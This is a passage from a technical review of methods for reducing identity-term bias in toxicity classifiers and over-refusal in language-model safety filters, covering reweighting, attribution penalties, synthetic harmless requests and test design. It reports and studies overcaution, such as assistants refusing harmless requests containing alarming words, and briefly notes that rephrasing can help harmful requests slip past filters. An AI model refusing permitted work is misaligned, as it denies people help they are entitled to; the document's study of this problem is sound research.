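w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Q(y) is the share of comments that should have label y, set to that label's share of the whole dataset. P(y | z) is the probability of that label for comments with the same identity terms and length, estimated with a simple classifier. Training multiplies the model's error on each comment by that comment's weight.

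Of the 60 short comments with "lesbian", the 36 toxic ones each get a weight of 0.096 / 0.6 = 0.16, and the 24 harmless ones each get 0.904 / 0.4 = 2.26. The toxic comments then count as 5.8 and the harmless ones as 54.2. The total is still 60, and the toxic share is 9.6%. Reaching that share without weights would take 315 new sentences.

On the Wikipedia data, weighting reduced the false positive equality difference to 4.798, compared with 5.294 for Dixon and colleagues' added passages. The AUC on ordinary comments was 0.956 with weighting and 0.959 with added passages. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for added passages from the earlier paper, so small differences may reflect changes in the set-up. They ran both methods themselves on the much larger Civil Comments data, where the difference fell from 3.088 to 0.180 with 15,249 added comments and to 0.085 with weighting. Weighting also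 cut the overall false positive rate on templates from 3.5% to 0.1%, so the model did not even out the error rates by wrongly flagging sentences about every group.

Weighting takes less work than generating text and adds no new data that could be mislabeled. But it cannot supply contexts that the dataset lacks. If none of the 24 harmless comments quotes abuse in order to object to it, counting them more than twice will not teach the model to allow such comments. Weighting also reduces each toxic comment to about a sixth its normal influence, which wastes examples of real abuse. Sturman and colleagues later developed a related method, fair data reweighting, for correcting the output of closed classifiers.

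A more direct approach is to penalise the model for relying on group names. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, estimate how much each word contributes to the score using a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input x′, moves towards the real text x in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each part of the input along the way:

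attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The attribution aᵢ of a word is the sum over the numbers that represent it. Liu and Avci then add the squared attributions of all identity terms to the ordinary loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ aᵢ², summed over the identity terms in the text

The model can lower this penalty only by giving the group's name less influence on the score. On the Wikipedia data, the score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. On template sentences, the false positive equality difference fell from 2.77 to 0.01. On real comments that contained identity terms, the AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.949. False positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments, while false negatives rose only from 5.7% to 5.8%.

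Liu and Avci also tried a cruder form of weighting, in which every comment with an identity term counted ten times as much, whatever its label. The false positive equality difference rose slightly, to 2.90. This weighting does not change the proportion of those comments that are toxic, whereas Zhang and colleagues' weighting does.

The attribution penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, or to six with a rougher estimate that used 10 steps instead of 50. Developers can avoid most of the extra time by training normally first and adding the penalty for the last few rounds. Two such rounds came close to the full result on template sentences, although the F1 score on real comments with identity terms fell from 0.692 to 0.660. The penalty also requires a list of terms, and it makes the model ignore those terms even when someone uses one as an insult, as in "That's so gay".

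## When the classifier is closed or is a large language model

A site that buys toxicity scores from a commercial service cannot retrain the classifier, and retraining a large language model may cost too much. Developers can instead train a small model on the classifier's outputs, give a language model a little extra training, or correct its answers as they arrive.

### A small model on top of existing classifiers

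Sturman and colleagues left Detoxify and two internal Google classifiers unchanged. Together, the three classifiers turn each text into 34 numbers, such as scores for "insult", "identity attack" and "sensitive topic". A random forest, which combines the decisions of many small decision trees, uses these numbers to score the text for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence. The forest learns from texts labelled under the developers' own policy, so it also reconciles the source classifiers' different definitions. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate was 32.4% higher than that of the best source classifier.

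The correction has four steps:

1. Train a first forest on the original texts. On separate validation texts, calculate each group's average score, once for safe texts and once for unsafe ones.
2. Have a language model rewrite each training text that names a group so that it names the other groups in the same category, and copy the label. "My Muslim friend went to mosque" becomes "My Hindu friend went to temple".
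3. Draw extra examples from this balanced set, mostly about the groups with the worst averages.
4. Train a second forest on the balanced set and the extra examples.

The third step is called fair data reweighting. For safe texts, the loss Lᵢ of group i is its average score, which should be low. For unsafe texts, it is 1 minus the average score. The share of the extra examples that come from group i is:

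pᵢ = exp(β × Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × Lⱼ)

If safe texts about one group average 0.30 and those about each of two others average 0.10, the first group supplies 38% of the extra safe examples with β = 1 and 79% with β = 10. A second setting, λ, determines how much each extra example counts in training. Both settings need tuning. In one series of tests, a λ of 0.01 for safe texts made the variance between groups more than 20 times as large, while a λ of 1 reduced it by 29.5%. Raising β from 1 to 50 cut the largest gap between sexual orientations from 0.122 to 0.074, and raising it further changed little.

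The table shows how the second forest differed from the first.

| Measure | Hate | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Average counterfactual variance | −66.2% | −61.9% |
| AUPRC, counterfactual test set | +13.9% | +12.8% |
| AUPRC, original test set | −1.8% | −0.1% |

The correction lowered the hate score of a question about what to tell someone who is coming out as gay from 0.50 to 0.02, and raised that of a request for a letter threatening Latinos from 0.11 to 0.94. The second forest relied less on the "identity attack" and "sensitive topic" scores, which had contributed 71.5% of the hate prediction in the first forest and were higher for safe texts about Black people than for safe texts about most other groups.

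It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reweighting. The first forest was trained without rewritten texts, so the rewriting alone may explain much of it. The same rewriting process also produced both the counterfactual test set and the new training texts, which makes the test easier than one using new comments from real users.

The source classifiers also limit what the method can do. Two texts with the same 34 scores always get the same result, even if one is abusive and the other is not. Sturman and colleagues warn that performance may drop sharply if every useful score has a similar bias. A major update to a source classifier may require retraining the forest, and a site that buys its scores does not control when those updates happen.

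Copying labels to rewritten texts can introduce errors, so the team had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correct the grammar and flag texts in which the new group did not fit. One safe prompt, "How can I find a cool LGBTQ+ bar?", had become "How can I find a cool straight bar?", which readers could take as a wish to exclude gay people. After reviewing the flagged prompts by hand, the team removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts, or 0.3%. This figure does not estimate the error rate, because any wrong labels that Gemini missed stayed in the data.

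### Harmless requests with alarming words

Safety filters built on language models can make a similar mistake with words unrelated to identity. A filter may block "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, because "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests in its training data. An assistant can make the same mistake by refusing to answer, which researchers call over-refusal.

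Some recent filters do well on simple cases. XSTest is a public test with 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", and 200 unsafe ones. LR-Guard, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.0% of the safe prompts. Its F1 score of 95.26% implies that it missed 9 of the unsafe ones, or 4.5%.

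Synthetic harmless requests can reduce such errors in assistants. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, generated 16,000 of these requests across 44 safety topics. One language model writes a request that looks dangerous, a second judges whether it is, and several others try to answer it. The process keeps a request only if at least one of these models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. Each training answer distinguishes the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, then responds to the safe one. The researchers added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general training examples.

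A much smaller set of harmless examples can work if it closely matches the harmful training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests, changing only what made them harmful. A request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about retrieving documents from one "legally and securely". When they trained a model to refuse harmful requests, using about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless examples, it also refused 95.8% of school maths problems. When they used 248 rewrites instead, it refused 1.0%.

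Looser paraphrases of the rewrites worked less well. Refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21.1% with the close rewrites to 60.3% with the loosest ones, while the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. Even with the close rewrites, refusals in this experiment remained above their level before safety training on all five sets of harmless requests, although Xue and colleagues write that they fell below it.

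Pairs can also teach a model which requests within one subject a policy allows and which it prohibits. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. In one version, training it only to refuse the harmful requests raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. In another version, they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, false refusals fell from 507 to 64, but the number of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 125 to 189.

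The same team also tried 11,955 synthetic harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording, which again reduced false refusals. The requests' effect on safety is uncertain because the main text reports fewer harmful answers than with refusal training alone, but a figure caption reports more.

Developers can also change the training answers rather than the requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" from refusals and kept only the explanation of why the request was harmful. They suspect that models learn to connect the stock phrase with alarming words. A model trained on complete refusals refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on explanations alone gave instructions.

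The table shows both kinds of error for one model from each study.

| Change to the training data | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| FalseReject examples added (Llama 3 8B) | 55.4% → 35.3% | 5.3% → 4.4% |
| Close rewrites in place of general examples (Llama 3 8B, uncensored version) | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Harmless counterparts added (Qwen3 8B) | 32.9% → 4.2% | 8.1% → 12.3% |
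| Explanations without stock refusals (Llama 3.1 8B) | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different tests and ways of recognising a refusal. Three of the four changes made the model answer more harmful requests. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how common such requests are. If 99 harmless political requests arrive for every harmful one, and all are as difficult as those in the test pairs, the harmless counterparts prevent about 685 false refusals for each additional harmful request the model answers. A developer might accept that trade-off for political slogans but not for instructions that could get someone killed.

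FalseReject is the exception in the table, but its measure is lenient. A cautious partial answer counts as a success for both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that always gave one would get a perfect score. The training answers are written in a similar style. The gain was also much larger on test requests from the same generator as the training data than on OR-Bench, the separate synthetic test in the table. On the same-generator requests, false refusals fell from 42.6% to 1.2%.

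All four models are small, and current commercial assistants may respond differently to the same training. The refusal rates are also averages over many subjects, so they don't show whether a model still refuses harmless questions about some groups more often. To find out, developers need to compare refusals by the group named in the request, as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

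Training on more harmless examples could also make a model easier to fool with a harmful request placed in an innocent setting. FalseReject tested several known methods of evading safety training and found that its models resisted them at least as well as before. Developers who use other data should run such tests themselves.

### Corrections without training

Some corrections need no training. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) estimated which word in a request had triggered the refusal. The best of their three methods found the right word 82% of the time. They then tried telling the model to ignore the word, having a language model rephrase the request, and reducing the attention the model gives the word. The first two work with a closed service, but the third requires access to the model's internal calculations.

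Rephrasing helped most with harmless requests. For Llama 2 13B, it cut the share of these that the model failed to answer from 13.2% to 2.5%, but raised the share of unsafe requests answered from 28.5% to 32.0%. With reduced attention, the model failed to answer 3.6% of harmless requests and answered 44.0% of unsafe ones. Telling the model to ignore the word had the smallest effect on both shares, at 7.9% and 30.5%. A weakness of rephrasing is that removing alarming words from a harmful request can also help it get past a filter.

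Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a correction for language models that score hate speech. Their method, FairToT, replaces the group in a sentence with several others and has the model score every version. It then calculates a risk:

R = ½ × min(θ, 0.25) / 0.25 + ½ × θ_E

Here θ is the variance of the scores across the versions of one sentence. The second term, θ_E, measures how much the effect of naming each group varies across sentences, averaged over the groups. If R is at least 0.35, the model gets a second prompt with instructions to judge the sentence without regard to the group and to give all versions nearly equal scores. In one example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for Black people, white people and immigrants became 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

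On one dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average variance fell from more than 0.11 to about 0.00007 in most set-ups. But the prompt dictates this result, because it includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in a repeating pattern so that they are not identical. For four groups, the offsets are −0.01, 0, +0.01 and −0.01, which have a variance of 0.000069. The remaining variance is therefore what one would expect if the model gave every version the same score and then added the offsets. This shows that the model followed the instructions, but it doesn't show whether its scores were right.

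Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they evaluated FairToT only on implicit hate speech. Their results therefore cannot show whether it reduces false positives on harmless sentences.

The method is also less selective than its phrase "when to invoke" suggests. In the detailed worked example, θ_E is 0.86, which adds 0.43 to the risk. That alone exceeds the threshold of 0.35, so the method would correct every sentence, even one whose scores did not vary.

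For a site with many comments, the amount of computation matters too. With four groups, FairToT has to score the neutral template and each group's version, then run the second prompt if the risk is high. Sturman and colleagues' forest needs only one pass through each source classifier and a small calculation. The forest requires labelled training data, but its developers can measure how the correction affects accuracy before they use it.

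## Whether gains on short sentences reach longer, real text

Researchers usually test retrained classifiers on short made-up sentences, but sites moderate real comments, many of them several sentences long. A classifier could improve greatly on "I am a gay man" and hardly at all on a long comment about gay marriage.

### What template scores can and cannot show

Template sentences have clear labels and differ only in the group they name, so they are good at exposing errors tied to a specific term. Borkan and colleagues consider them best at revealing such errors when they are very large.

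Because template sentences are short and simple, testing a classifier on them doesn't show how it will treat a group's name in a longer comment. In "I am a gay man", the group's name is one word in five. In a comment of 48 words, the average for Civil Comments, it is one in 48. Suppose a classifier gave "gay" a value of 5 and every other word 0, then averaged the values. The short sentence would score 1.0 and the comment 0.10. Some neural networks instead keep the strongest signal wherever it occurs, so they could flag a long comment because of one word.

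Template sets also contain few contexts, even when they have many sentences. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) used five templates from a later version of Jigsaw's set. These templates produced about 75,700 sentences, 95% of them from a single template.

Seshadri and colleagues then tested how much the wording matters. They wrote 43 variants of the five templates with roughly the same meaning, for example changing "[name] is a [adjective] [group]" to "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [group]". They kept only variants that most of a small group of language-processing experts accepted. They trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and compared its false positive and false negative equality differences on the original and reworded sentences.

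| Template | Sentences | False positive difference, original → reworded | False negative difference, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and adjective | 72,000 | 7.52 → 5.65 | 1.21 → 2.80 |
| "Being" and adjective | 1,600 | 3.71 → 1.66 | 1.91 → 3.42 |
| "You are" and adjective | 1,600 | 19.2 → 14.9 | 0.24 → 0.56 |
| Verb and adjective | 400 | 10.2 → 10.7 | 5.60 → 2.19 |
| "Am" or "hate" and noun | 100 | 1.96 → 1.93 | 1.96 → 6.41 |
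| All | 75,700 | 7.69 → 5.78 | 1.22 → 2.77 |

Rewording the "being" sentences lowered the overall false positive difference by 25% and raised the false negative difference by 127%, although the classifier had not changed. A developer using the original sentences would conclude that false positives vary more between groups than false negatives do, but would conclude the opposite from the reworded ones.

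The 25% fall is nearly as large as the 29% fall that Jigsaw achieved by adding balanced Wikipedia passages. Jigsaw tested its models on the same templates before and after, so its result holds for those templates, but the gain could be quite different with other wording, even at the same length.

Lengthening a test sentence can also change the result. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, altered two tests of whether language models associate occupations with a gender. One test asks whom a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence where an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time from now on. The researchers added clauses that have no bearing on the answer, such as "who just returned from the beach". Which of two models appeared more biased depended on where they put the clause.

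In the other test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Negating the verbs in these sentences cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40. Selvam and colleagues also drew a random tenth of the occupation list 100 times, and the ranking of several models varied from draw to draw. Neither test concerns toxicity, but both show that a bias score can depend heavily on sentence details unrelated to the group.

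Testing on machine-written sentences may also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 40% of the test data came from GPT-3 and the rest from people, and accuracy was 20% higher on the GPT-3 text. The two kinds of text differ in subject as well as style, so the GPT-3 text may simply have been easier to classify.

### Jigsaw's comparison by length

The most direct evidence on length comes from Borkan and colleagues, who compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless data, most of it short. On template sentences, the terms with the worst scores improved a lot. In the table below, BPSN AUC compares harmless texts about a group with toxic texts from the rest of the data. The average equality gap compares those same harmless texts with other harmless texts, and zero means no overall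 shift.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 → version 6 | Average equality gap, harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.26 → 0.32 |

For "homosexual", the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 57% to 9%, and for "gay" from 43% to 16%, but the equality gap barely changed. A gap of 0.47 means a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than another harmless sentence about 97% of the time. Retraining had mostly lowered the scores of these sentences below those of toxic ones, but not to the level of other harmless ones, so a site with a low threshold might still flag many of them. For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", the gap grew.

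Borkan and colleagues then scored real reader comments, 450,000 of which people had labeled with the groups mentioned. They reported results for groups with more than 100 comments of under 100 characters. Both versions of the classifier did worse on real comments than on templates, and their results varied more between groups. Broadly the same groups had the worst results in both tests, which suggests that template tests can show which groups are most affected even if they understate the problem.

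On comments under 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most groups. For example, the first version's scores for harmless and toxic comments about gay and lesbian people overlapped almost entirely, but the sixth version tended to give the harmless ones lower scores.

Results did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless data. This makes it more likely that the added data caused the gains for other groups, since a general improvement between versions would probably have helped every group. It also suggests that neutral examples about one group do little to improve results for another.

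The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths. Borkan and colleagues suggest that the correction may not have carried over to longer comments. The model may have learned that "gay" is harmless in a short comment but still treated it as harmful in a long one, because few of the new examples were that long.

They also point out that longer comments needed less correction. The first version was already more accurate and more even across groups on the full set of comments than on short ones. Jigsaw had put most of the new data where the training labels were most skewed, and retraining brought the bias in short comments roughly into line with the bias overall. On this account, the correction worked as Jigsaw intended.

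The smaller starting bias surely explains part of the result, but probably not all of it, because the sixth version still had bias to correct and the added data brought little improvement. In both versions and at both lengths, harmless comments about the groups tended to score higher than other harmless comments, especially when they were about Black, Jewish, or gay and lesbian people.

Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the figures for all comments include the short ones, and long comments about religion or race may contain more borderline cases. To isolate the effect of the group's name, researchers would have to replace only that name in long comments and see whether the score changes.

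Fryer and colleagues came close to this in 2022, with harmless reader comments of 10 to 45 words. To test Perspective, they generated versions without the reference to the group and compared its scores for the original comments with those for the rewrites that passed human review. For comments about Islam, the average toxicity score fell by 0.17 when they deleted the reference, by 0.15 when a language model rewrote the comment, and by 0.08 when they substituted Christian equivalents. The language model's rewrites lowered the average score by 0.25 for comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, though there were only 48 of these comments.

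Jigsaw had introduced its retrained model by 2019, so naming a group could still raise the score of an ordinary comment three years later. These figures are rough because the rewrites changed other words too and each method succeeded on a different set of comments. The small change with Christian equivalents might mean that Perspective gave higher scores to any mention of religion, in which case swapping one religion for another would hide part of the bias. The test did not include a version of the model without the added data, so it cannot show how much that data helped.

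### OpenAI's production text

OpenAI tested synthetic training data on longer text. According to Markov and colleagues, the text its moderation model scores in use, or production text, is usually much longer than the text in public datasets and often includes worked examples for a language model to imitate. The table shows how the AUPRC on production text, averaged over three training runs, changed with the addition of the 69,000 curated synthetic examples and then the 60,000 labelled production samples.

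| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With production samples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples raised the figure in seven of OpenAI's eight categories, so synthetic data can improve detection in long text. For hate, though, the production samples brought more than twice the gain (0.292 against 0.134) with fewer examples. OpenAI did not report a model trained with production samples and no synthetic ones, so it is unclear whether the synthetic data would still have helped once production samples were available.

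Some of these differences may be noise. The validation set contained about 5,500 production samples, and in random samples of such text, 0.17% was hateful and 0.25% was extremely graphic violence. If OpenAI drew the validation set at random, it would contain only about 9 hateful texts and 14 graphically violent ones. Averaging three training runs does not reduce the noise from this small sample, because all three were tested on the same texts.

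A second series of models is a further reason for caution. Markov and colleagues used domain-adversarial training, in which one part of the system is trained to distinguish public text from production text, while the main model learns to represent both so similarly that the first part cannot distinguish them. This method needs production text but no labels for it, and they used 100,000 samples. The next table shows the effect of the synthetic examples with and without this method.

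| Category | Ordinary training, without → with synthetic examples | Domain-adversarial training, without → with synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.551 | 0.491 → 0.476 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 → 0.570 | 0.643 → 0.577 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.093 | 0.453 → 0.507 |

The effect changed direction in all three categories. For threatening hate, adapting to unlabelled production text (0.643) worked better than adding 69,000 labelled synthetic examples (0.570). For hate as a whole, adding the synthetic examples with ordinary training worked better than either adaptation alone or the two methods combined. Developers who add synthetic examples should therefore repeat the comparison whenever they change the training method.

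All of these figures measure detection, but a model that detects hate well can still be biased. Suppose 10,000 texts include 17 hateful ones, all scored above 0.8, and 20 harmless ones that mention gay people, all scored 0.6. No harmless text scores higher than a hateful one, so the AUPRC is a perfect 1.0. A site that flags texts scoring above 0.5 would still flag all 20 harmless texts.

Markov and colleagues observed that the synthetic examples reduced the model's bias "to some degree" but did not fully eliminate it. They published no error rates by group for long text.

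### Models trained on test sentences or balanced posts

An experiment with HateCheck shows that a model can improve on short test sentences while getting worse on real posts. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) first trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on one of two collections of labelled tweets. They then trained it further on part of HateCheck and tested it on the rest. In some runs they held out one of the seven groups, and in others one of the 29 kinds of test sentence or a whole class of related kinds. The negation class, for example, contains both the hateful "[group] lives do not matter" and the harmless "No [group] deserves to die."

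Training on HateCheck raised accuracy most for held-out groups, less for held-out sentence types and not at all for held-out classes. The gain for held-out groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because HateCheck fills the same templates with each group's name and the model had already seen nearly every test sentence with a different name in it. Showing that retraining helps with unseen groups would also require testing on unseen sentences.

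Macro-F1 on the tweets fell significantly for both collections. For example, on a harmless tweet requesting a scholarship, written with a space between all the letters, the model's probability for the correct label fell from 98% to 1%. Every HateCheck sentence with spaces between the letters is hateful, and the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

The order of training probably made the loss worse. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, later ran similar experiments on sentiment, paraphrases and reading comprehension. Training on test sentences after the ordinary data sometimes produced models that passed the tests but failed badly on ordinary text. Mixing the two kinds of data limited the loss on ordinary text, sometimes improved results there, and raised scores on kinds of test sentence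 the model had not seen. Developers who add neutral-context examples to the original comments and train on everything together, as Jigsaw did, therefore run less risk of this loss.

A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues started from PLEAD, a set of human-written posts in which annotators had marked phrases such as the target of an attack or a threat. In real posts, certain insults go with certain groups. For instance, comparisons with terrorists are often aimed at Muslims. The researchers broke these links by combining the phrases so that every target appeared equally often with every expression and in every class. They then used two language models to turn the combinations into about 364,000 posts.

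They then trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, to recognise threatening speech on either human-written posts or a similar number of synthetic ones. The scores are a form of F1 for identifying such speech.

| Training data | Score on human posts | Score on synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 73.82 | 56.60 |
| Synthetic posts | 73.02 | 76.05 |

The model trained on synthetic posts did almost as well on human posts as the model trained on human posts. The latter lost 17 points when tested on the unusual combinations. Many of the synthetic posts were implausible, and Calabrese and colleagues kept them on purpose because realistic posts would bring back the links they wanted to break. This is the opposite of using GPT-2 to filter out unlikely swaps. Their result suggests that implausible sentences can still be useful training data.

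The transfer was easier than it would be for most developers because the synthetic posts reused phrases from the human ones and so shared much of their vocabulary. The comparison covered only threats, which annotators find easiest to agree on. It did not measure false positives by group or separate long posts from short ones.

Calabrese and colleagues also built a harder benchmark. Some of its tests use targets that do not occur in the synthetic training posts, some use expressions that do not occur there, and some use both. The new targets include veterans, pregnant people and Pacific Islanders. Replacing part of the human training data with synthetic posts improved results on this benchmark without lowering them on PLEAD. An expert who checked 800 of the benchmark's generated posts found that only 76% had the correct label, so the team had people validate the roughly 8,000 posts in the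 final version.

### Recent tests on short and long text

Some recent studies of bias still test only short sentences. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, had GPT-4 rewrite sentences about men as sentences about women and the reverse. They used automatic checks and human spot checks to try to keep the labels correct. They then compared a classifier trained with these rewrites to one trained on simple pronoun swaps.

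| Training data | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, male | Accuracy, female | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2% |
| With simple swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7% |
| With LGSA rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9% |

Simple swaps reduced the gap more, while LGSA gave the highest accuracy. But the task was only to decide whether a short sentence mentions "cash". The classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies, and a program that searched for the word would probably have done as well. Toxicity rarely depends on a single word, and Karri and Mallireddy did not test any long text.

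Judging by the published accuracies, the classifiers also seem to have been tested on different sentences. If every sentence counted as either male or female, the overall accuracies imply that about 74% of the test sentences were male for the original classifier and about 47% for the LGSA one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from an easier test.

For hate detection, synthetic training data seems to help on text from other sources. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on machine-written monologues of two or three sentences and tested them on four outside benchmarks. The average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 70.7% to 78.4%. A smaller detector already trained on Vidgen and colleagues' human-written examples improved from about 75.2% to 78.1%.

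Three of the four benchmarks contain real posts, and the other is machine-written. The results are therefore better evidence of transfer than a score on text from the same generator. However, they do not show whether the detectors stopped flagging neutral mentions of groups, because the F1 score combines those errors with all others.

Results on a single outside benchmark can mislead as well. Llama Guard 3 scored 85.3% on the machine-written benchmark and 55.5% on a collection of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. A detector from Cardiff scored 90.8% on one set of tweets and 68.8% on the same collection of comments. Because scores differ this much between test sets, a gain of a few points on one of them is weak evidence of how the model would do on another site.

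Large language models also over-flag both short and long comments. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) collected up to 5,000 false positives from each of several models on harmless reader comments of under ten words. To find out which topics each model associated with toxicity, the researchers had it describe the most likely speaker and situation for every comment. A smaller check with full-length comments gave consistent results, so the associations were not just a product of missing context. The researchers did not retrain any model to correct these associations.

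Longer text can also increase the opposite error, missed abuse. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the length of the input and the share of harmful sentences in it. Language models became worse at identifying exactly which sentences were harmful in longer, mixed inputs. The long inputs were not coherent texts like those people write, so results may differ for real comments and articles. Still, a model that flags fewer long harmless comments after retraining may have become worse at detecting anything in long text, so developers also need to track missed abuse by length.

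### A test that could settle the question

Several of these studies had part of a convincing test. Dixon and colleagues added random passages to a second model as a control, but measured bias only on templates. Borkan and colleagues used real comments and looked at length, but compared two versions of a product without such a control. Luz de Araujo and Roth held out groups and kinds of sentence, and Calabrese and colleagues held out targets and expressions, but none of them separated long text from short. Developers could combine these features by training four models of the same kind:

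- **Original:** the existing training comments only
- **Random:** the same comments plus harmless sentences that name no listed group
- **Short neutral:** the same comments plus short neutral-context examples
- **Mixed neutral:** the same comments plus neutral-context examples of all lengths

The three sets of added examples should be equal in size and come from the same generator. The random sentences should also match the short neutral examples in length, as in Jigsaw's experiment. Comparing the model trained on short neutral examples with the one trained on mixed lengths shows whether reducing bias on long comments requires long examples. A second random control, matched to the mixed lengths, would test whether any long harmless text helps. Developers should train each model about ten times to measure chance variation.

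Before training, they should set aside some identity terms and some templates, which gives four template scores:

| | Templates used in training | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Terms used in training | Has the model learned the added sentences? | Does it accept the term in new wording? |
| New terms | Does the wording carry over to another group? | Has it learned something more general? |

If the added examples were not built from templates, the left column can use the generator's prompts and the right column can use new ones. A model that does well only in the top left cell has probably memorised the added sentences. The bottom left cell is the weaker test of generalisation, because a model can pass it by recognising the rest of the sentence, as in the HateCheck experiment.

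The main test uses real comments that the models have not seen, divided into length bands of under 100, 100 to 500, and over 500 characters. Civil Comments would be a poor choice for models trained on it, such as one version of Detoxify. Each band needs harmless and toxic comments, both with and without mentions of a listed group. Several people should label each comment, including some who know how members of the group talk about themselves.

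Developers should also set a separate threshold for each model so that every model catches the same share of all toxic comments, for example 80%. Otherwise a retrained model could appear less biased just because its scores are lower. They should then check whether the retrained model misses more abuse of the listed groups, since it could do so and still catch the same share overall.

For each length band, the gain from the neutral-context examples is:

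gain = (FPR of random model − FPR of neutral model, comments about groups) − (the same difference, comments that name no group)

FPR is the false positive rate. The second part removes any general improvement. Here is how the result might look, with invented figures for the random and short neutral models:

| Length | False positives, comments about groups | False positives, other comments | Gain |
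|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 characters | 18% → 9% | 4% → 4% | 9 points |
| 100 to 500 characters | 12% → 10% | 4% → 4% | 2 points |
| Over 500 characters | 9% → 8% | 5% → 4% | 0 points |

In this example, the gain disappears in long comments, for which there are the same two possible explanations as in Jigsaw's comparison. Developers can use a swap test to tell which is right. They take harmless comments of over 500 characters, replace the group's name with a word that fits equally well, and score both versions with the random model. If the original name raises the score by only 0.01 on average, there was almost no bias to correct in long comments. If it raises the score by 0.15 in both the random model and the short neutral model, retraining on short sentences did not correct the bias in long comments. Developers can then use the mixed neutral model to check whether longer examples solve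 the problem.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 10% to 7%, developers need roughly 1,350 harmless comments per group and length band for such a test if each model scores a different set, and fewer if both models score the same comments and mostly agree. Civil Comments, one of the largest sources, has about 7,900 harmless comments marked as referring to gay or lesbian people but only about 1,970 that refer to transgender people, or some 660 per band if they divide evenly. For smaller groups, developers would have to collect and label more comments or accept that they can detect only large changes.

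## New errors that the added data can cause

The added sentences can teach a classifier new errors even if retraining stops it from flagging harmless comments about a group. These sentences often come from a single source, so they share features such as tidy punctuation, a stock phrase or unusual politeness. Since they are also all labeled "harmless", the classifier can learn to judge a comment harmless by those features instead of its meaning.

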